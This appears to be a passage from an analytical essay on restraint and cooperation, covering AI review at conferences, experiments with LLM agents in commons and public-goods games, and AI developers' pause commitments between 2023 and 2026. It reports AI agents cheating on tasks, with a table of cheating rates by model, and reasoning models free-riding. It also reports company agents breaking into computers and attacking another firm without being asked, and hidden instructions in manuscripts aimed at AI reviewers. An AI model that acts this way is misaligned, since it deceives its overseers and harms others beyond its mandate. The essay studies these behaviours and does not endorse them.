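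The second row is an assurance game. If everyone checks, nobody wants to stop. But once 34 members delegate, the others do better by delegating too, and everyone's payoff eventually falls to 9. No member will then go back to checking unless at least 66 others do. No lasting penalty is necessary, but the members have to switch back together, which an institution could arrange by announcing a date.

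"Lock-in" can therefore describe either game, and the remedy depends on which game it is. Hila recommends discussion within groups and rules from institutions. Discussion could be enough in the second game, but probably not in the first.

The model assumes its payoffs without data to support them. In particular, nobody has shown that the quality of a profession's work falls once enough of its members delegate. Hila's account is most useful for explaining why careful people might stop checking even if they think the new norm is worse.

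### AI that makes checking cheaper

Models can also do some of the checking. Wang and colleagues report that the AI conference AAAI-26 gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human ones. The system finished them all in less than 24 hours. Survey respondents often preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy. The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation, so people still made the decisions.

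AI can allow much lighter penalties by checking more work, even if its checks are less accurate. Suppose human inspectors can examine 10% of a profession's work and catch 90% of the violations they examine. The chance of detection is 9%, so deterring a gain of 2.9 requires a penalty of about 32. Suppose instead that a machine examines everything, catches half the violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest work. By the earlier condition, (q − f)F > g, a penalty of about 5.9 is enough. But if all 100 members are honest, the machine will wrongly flag about one of them each round, so somebody has to hear appeals.

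AI can also help people meet a standard, so fewer of them need to be punished. At ICLR in 2025, an AI system suggested improvements to 18,946 randomly chosen reviews, and reviewers revised 5,031 of them. Evaluators found the revised reviews clearer and more informative. Reviewers who can easily improve their own reviews have less to gain from submitting text written by a model.

However, these systems mostly judge the quality of a paper or review, not whether its author kept a promise. An AI reviewer may detect that the evidence doesn't support a claim, but it can't determine who wrote the text. ICML's hidden instructions were unusual because the model a reviewer used to break the rule also revealed the violation.

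People also adapt to automated checks. Wang and colleagues cite manuscripts with hidden instructions meant to influence AI reviewers, and experiments in which authors used an AI reviewer's feedback to get higher ratings from it without improving their evidence. An author can ask a model to mark 50 drafts, which he can't ask of a human reviewer. In another demonstration, researchers produced three differently worded versions of a paper in about two hours each, and every version stayed below the usual warning levels for copied text. A detection rate measured before people know about a check may therefore overstate how much the check catches a year later.

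### Cooperation among AI agents

If AI agents increasingly write, review and negotiate for people, whether a norm lasts may depend partly on how the agents treat one another. Researchers have adapted experiments on human cooperation to study these interactions.

#### Shared resources

A common test is GovSim, a simulated fishery from 2024. As *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, agents decide each month how many fish to catch and then discuss the results. The fish reproduce, so the group can keep fishing for the full 12 months if it limits its total catch, but the game ends early if the stock collapses. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), all but a small fraction of the original models failed to keep the fishery going, mostly because they reasoned badly about the long-term effects of their catches. These failures are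 weak evidence about willingness to cooperate, since even a selfish fisherman loses by destroying the stock he depends on.

Later models have also had trouble in commons games. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two small versions of GPT-5.4, among others, in games based on GovSim. In one version with reasoning switched on, these four models averaged 0.8 to 1.6 surviving agents per game. The study tested behaviour during a collapse, so it doesn't show whether the newer models do better than those of 2024 in ordinary conditions.

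#### Sanctions

Punishment helped the students in Zurich cooperate, but it doesn't seem to work the same way among AI agents. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group whose members could pay to sanction one another and a group without sanctions, much as human participants had in 2006. Its main finding was that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became free riders. One explanation is that careful reasoning about a public goods game leads to the selfish answer, while a model that imitates what people usually write may pick up their habit of cooperating.

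*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had LLM agents play a four-player public goods game over ten rounds. The option to punish raises people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens, but it did not increase cooperation among the agents at any model size tested. Some agents punished the largest contributors, as people did in several of the 16 cities studied in 2008. But in the models that did this most, it began in the first round, before anyone had punished them, so it can't have been revenge.

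A profession therefore shouldn't use simulated members to test a system of fines. The experiments with people suggest that anger at free riders motivates much human punishment, and the agents behaved as though nothing comparable motivated them.

#### A bad example in the team

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether agents cheat more after hearing from a peer who cheats. Seven current models had a chance to cheat while working in a team with a peer who was silent, honest or deviant. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, with 60 agents in each cell.

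| Model | Silent peer | Honest peer | Deviant peer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved most like a conditional cooperator, cheating less beside an honest peer and more beside a deviant one. Qwen3.7-Plus showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The two Claude models never cheated, although more than 90% of their agents read the peer's message. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, but none of its agents read the message, so the peer could not have influenced it. At least on this task, the choice of model affected cheating far more than the peer's example did. *CheatBench* found that agents that rarely cheat on one kind of task may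 cheat often on another.

Shared AI models could change how restraint spreads through a profession. The human cascades described earlier spread from member to member. If thousands of members use the same model, their agents will tend to behave alike, and an update by its developer could make all of them more honest or less honest overnight. A community could then protect a norm by persuading a few developers, which may be easier than watching every member.

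But a member who wants to cheat can switch to another model. When Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past reports, participants preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. One developer's restraint then prevents little, just as a weapons scientist's refusal may prevent little if someone else can do the work. A professional body still has to hold the person who chose the agent responsible for what it does.

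## AI companies that promised to hold back, 2023 to 2026

A few developers decide how most AI agents behave, so a developer's restraint can matter more than any user's. Since 2023 several AI companies have promised to slow down or stop under certain conditions. They compete fiercely, see only part of what their rivals do, and have mostly made promises that nobody could enforce.

### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's first promise

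In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published the open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. The pause had to include all the key developers and be one that outsiders could verify, so the letter didn't ask any company to stop alone. If the companies didn't arrange a pause quickly, governments were to impose one. No leading developer announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, that July.

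In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, says he thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. He asks what researchers would have done with the extra time, since the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This objection to pausing too early is compatible with a promise to pause later.

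In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards that models at each level would need. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

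This promise had an escape clause, though many people thought it was unconditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic was therefore a conditional cooperator even before it changed the policy in 2026.

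Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar policies, and such policies became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Imitation was only part of the cause, because governments also asked for these policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised there not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain limits. But each company set its own limits, and the promise required no sacrifice until a model came near them.

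### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, without the earlier promise to pause. It gives a collective action problem as the reason, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

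Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore reacting to defection it expected from its rivals, as a player in an assurance game does when he doubts that the others will cooperate. This supports the pessimists, since a promise to hold back collapsed before anyone took advantage of it.

Anthropic's argument is the same as the weapons scientist's excuse that if he quit, someone less careful would replace him. The argument is weaker if rivals would do only part of the work Anthropic gave up, or if a pause would persuade some of them to be more careful.

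Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A rule that penalizes a company for reporting danger can leave everyone else less informed about it. ICLR's disclosure rule created a similar problem for reviewers who admitted to heavy use of a model.

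#### What replaced it

Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. It also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to publish a list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". It now recommends stronger measures, such as securing models against theft by the best-equipped governments, for the whole industry, but does not promise to follow them alone.

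Other promises depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay development? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | To make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can make that argument | To be at least as safe overall as those rivals | Yes, until it is |
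| Strong evidence shows that a rival has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation: several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay. The requirement that every rival be safe is also hard to meet. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard, all five meet it only 33% of the time. Anthropic is like the member of the profession of 100 who holds back only if all 99 others do.

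Williams and Freund note that the starting point has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals didn't have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

This matters even though both policies are conditional. If two companies each promise to match the other, neither has a reason to relax when both start out strict, but when both start out lax, each can wait indefinitely for the other to become stricter. Anthropic's promise to be strict when it has a clear lead could end this waiting, but only if some company gets far enough ahead.

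#### What the critics said

Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted governments to act. Admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report, and then justifying going ahead, would not have the same effect. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks in return.

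They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and say why, rather than keep it and fall behind, or keep it and use the escape clause when the time came. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also valued the new reports, although Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress and commits to independent review only in narrow circumstances.

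When a company admits it doesn't intend to keep a promise, everyone else benefits, because rivals and governments can stop relying on it. But if people had believed the promise, it was doing some good, and Anthropic's withdrawal gave its rivals less reason to expect restraint.

Anthropic faced little punishment for withdrawing the promise. Some people lost trust in the company, but investors still made its share sale that November the largest on record. Most of those investors probably cared little whether Anthropic would pause, so they were unlikely to enforce the promise. Yet in the same week that it dropped the promise, Anthropic accepted a ban from federal agencies rather than give up its limits on military use.

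Another criticism was that a company that blamed a collective action problem should ask for much stronger regulation. By June, Anthropic was doing so. Amodei wrote that safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws because nothing more had seemed possible, but that the evidence of AI's risks had since become undeniable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying governments should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards.

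### The September essay and the pauses

That summer, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers: OpenAI and Anthropic in July, Meta in August and Google in September (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei proposed three steps:

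1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed immediately to giving outside evaluators access, whatever its rivals did. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the access would be permanent. Outside checks would help even a selfish company that wanted to restrain itself only if others did, because it could find out whether they had.

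Rivals quickly expressed support. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing". OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies should start building public confidence without waiting for new laws, but added that pacing did not mean stopping. OpenAI now prepares a written safety argument before starting a training run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

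OpenAI also made a larger sacrifice. It paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). KTVU reports that it also halted the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that the company at one point suspended a quarter of its production engineering projects to free engineers for security work.

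This is some evidence that restraint can be in a company's own interest. OpenAI's systems had caused trouble that it would be held responsible for, so it had reason to pause regardless of what its rivals did. But OpenAI says that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It also says that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company in an assurance game would have this problem, but a company that wanted an excuse to hold back less next time could make the same complaint, so the complaint doesn't establish OpenAI's motives.

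#### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for evaluators.

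The accord brought in companies that had made no such promise before. But signing it, like signing the European parties' code on AI images, didn't require giving up much, so it is weak evidence that a company will hold back when that means giving up a lot.

#### What the evaluators got

Anthropic acted on its promise about evaluators in October, when it agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Rivals and regulators could not have measured this from outside.

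The access was still less than Amodei had proposed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic and OpenAI for the commitment but wrote that neither had given evaluators everything an employee can see. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and giving outsiders access is expensive and inconvenient. The limits matter because evaluators are supposed to find violations that a company would prefer to hide.

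### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next generation of models from November until January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports several other measures:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its systems for detecting misuse.
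- It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones.

Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. He said no safety or security incident had caused it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports his explanation that safety measures had to keep up with development.

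These are Anthropic's descriptions of its own conduct. A company might postpone pretraining because of technical problems or to use its computers for something else, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that from restraint. Moving senior staff is more convincing than announcing good intentions, because it takes capable people away from work that earns money. Evaluators inside the company could confirm whether the moves happened.

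The delay was also only partial. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic nevertheless delayed a model in November, which its policy did not require. A few weeks before, as Constantin reports, it had said that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. Under version 3.0 of the policy, passing this threshold requires steps such as closer monitoring and more security research, but Anthropic must delay a model only if rivals are far behind or all have strong safeguards. In February the company had dropped a promise to pause, yet it still delayed this model, so a written commitment seems to be a poor guide to whether a company will hold back.

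#### OpenAI's proposal

A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going past each one. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and asked other developers to make the same commitment.

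OpenAI's reason for wanting common rules is close to Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as saying shared standards would keep companies that exercise "greater caution" from falling behind.

Limits on capability require a way to measure it. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI would use it together with other tests.

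Perplexity has serious weaknesses for this purpose. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay below an agreed limit while making its models much more capable. OpenAI also calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The same problem weakened ICLR's rule on disclosing AI use.

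### What rivals did in the meantime

Google kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a page hostile to Amodei's proposal, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding ability. On 29 November, Constantin reports, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's advance to self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to slow.

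Google had not promised to delay its models, so it broke no agreement by releasing them. Its releases also can't have been a response to Anthropic's delay, because they came before Amodei announced it. They show only that one of Anthropic's main rivals released models while Anthropic held back. It is unclear whether Meta, xAI or Chinese developers slowed down or sped up during those weeks.

The delay's effect on Anthropic's position depends on how far ahead it was. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". By his estimate, the leading American developers are usually a few months apart at most, and they rarely lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. If rivals didn't slow down and Anthropic made up none of the time, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months over a Chinese one.

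Investors did not seem alarmed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report, says Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9%, to $106.45. One day's trading doesn't show that investors approved of the delay. The main cost would come later, if customers moved to other companies' newer models.

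So far, restraint has neither collapsed nor clearly spread. Pessimists can point to Anthropic's abandoned promise and Google's releases. But they would not have expected Anthropic to delay its next model in a close race, 11 days after listing its shares and nine months after giving up its promise to delay.

### The race to the top

Amodei theorizes that restraint could spread without a law through what he calls a "race to the top". A careful company develops better safety practices, and its rivals copy them to avoid losing staff, customers or public approval. He says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

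A company that doesn't adopt the practice loses recruits, and this loss is the sanction. Suppose two companies compete, a safety practice costs 1, and a company that has it attracts staff worth 2 from a rival that doesn't.

| | Rival adopts | Rival does not adopt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Adopt** | −1, −1 | 1, −2 |
| **Do not adopt** | −2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better by adopting the practice, whatever the other does. But when both adopt it, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the public, so competition can increase safety as well as reduce it.

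If the practice costs 5 instead of 1, a company that adopts it alone loses 3, so neither company will adopt it. With these numbers, competition for staff supports only practices that cost less than 2. That competition could be enough to spread safety reports and the use of outside evaluators, but delaying a model by weeks or months probably costs a company more than it would gain in recruitment.

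The record fits this pattern fairly well. Safety policies and evaluators spread from Anthropic to its rivals, though no rival has clearly copied its delay yet. But the companies were also under political pressure and had just disclosed a series of break-ins, so they might have accepted evaluators even if no recruit had mentioned them.

Mowshowitz objects that candidates who want to work at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in, which could mislead rivals about how much recruits care about safety. His more serious objection is that a company that sets an example by being among the leaders also pushes its rivals to develop AI faster. If its safety practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, the trade-off is a bad one. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, but says a leading company can also do more to raise other companies' standards. He thinks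 Anthropic's record justifies the strategy on the whole, though as its chief executive he is not a neutral judge.

### The case for binding rules

By November Amodei thought voluntary measures were not enough. He argued that only a law could make every company comply, UA.News reports. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), his reason was that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments can be enough to endanger the public.

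Safety then follows the weakest-link rule, so the least careful company sets the level for everyone. A company that defects also endangers itself, but this won't restrain one that thinks the danger is imaginary. A law can restrain such a company, but the race to the top can't be relied on to do so, because the company's staff and customers may also think the danger is imaginary.

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with five elements:

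- Companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model, use it internally or release it.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.
- The government can block a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safety.

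He would accept a much longer waiting period if every company had to observe one. If a company produced a new frontier model every 180 days and needed each one to build the next, the 14-day wait that Anthropic has imposed on itself would lengthen the cycle by 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 33% to 50%. The actual effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

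A company can, without contradicting itself, follow a mild rule alone and ask for a strict one that binds everybody. Hockey players did the same when they voted for helmets but played without them. But a company gives up little by asking for a law if Congress is unlikely to pass it. InfoCom reports that President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has used the fear of Chinese competition to argue for lighter ones. Anthropic's delay of its own models is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its proposals to Congress.

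#### Regulatory capture

One objection is that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who argues that established companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply and would use the law to shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei, who says a great deal about controlling AI, never discusses how to control the officials who could switch it off.

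Amodei responds to the worry about newcomers by saying that the laws Anthropic has supported spare small companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their main provisions only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups dispute whether such thresholds protect them, according to Lawfare. For example, a small company that builds its products on a large developer's models may pay more when that developer's costs rise.

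Some of Amodei's proposals would not help an established company much. He opposes a broad federal ban on state AI laws, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through negligence even if they obey the new rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. But his proposal to restrict exports to China would also weaken some of Anthropic's competitors. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policies and argues that the company's safety claims can diverge from its concrete interests.

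A commercial motive doesn't make a rule bad. The league's helmet rule would have been just as useful if a helmet manufacturer had lobbied for it. But a commercial motive is a reason to have people without a stake in the companies set the limits.

#### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce normally break antitrust law. If AI companies agreed to delay their next models by six weeks, they could appear to be doing this, even if safety were their only purpose. Amodei says some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

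Altman's remark that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption is compatible with this, because the two men were talking about different things. A company can hire auditors, publish safety arguments or delay its own model without asking anyone, but it needs legal protection to tell a rival, "we will wait if you will." Conditional cooperators need that promise, so antitrust law makes an assurance game harder to solve.

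A law could avoid the problem by imposing the same delay on everyone. Governments could also exempt safety agreements from competition law. Companies might use the exemption to keep prices high or agree on weak safeguards, so a regulator would have to see the agreements.

#### Rivals abroad

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If it delayed every American company by six weeks, they would keep their positions relative to one another, but their shared lead over China would shrink. By Amodei's estimate of that lead, the United States would still be ahead after one such delay, though probably not after many.

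He would protect the lead by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China and ending Chinese access to data centres in other countries. He would also make it harder to steal American models or to train new models on their answers. This could give American companies more time to be careful. But it might make an agreement with China harder, because a country that others are trying to keep behind has less reason to hold back. In the KU Leuven group's model, the laggard keeps racing for a similar reason.

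Amodei also supports talks, and has praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline lets governments exchange warnings, but it can't prove that either side has slowed down.

#### Critics who want a ban

Some critics think slowing down is not nearly enough. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. People who hold this view think a six-week delay only postpones work that nobody should be doing.

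Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The first reason counts only against a pause that leaves some countries out, while the other two would apply even if the whole world stopped.

Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody. If he would, the obstacle is coordination, which assurance or enforcement might remove. If he wouldn't, he disagrees with his critics about the danger, and proof that other countries were holding back wouldn't change his mind.

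Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice in time. The 2023 policy specified capability levels at which Anthropic would have to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but the new assurance has no such thresholds, so nobody outside the company could tell when it should take effect.
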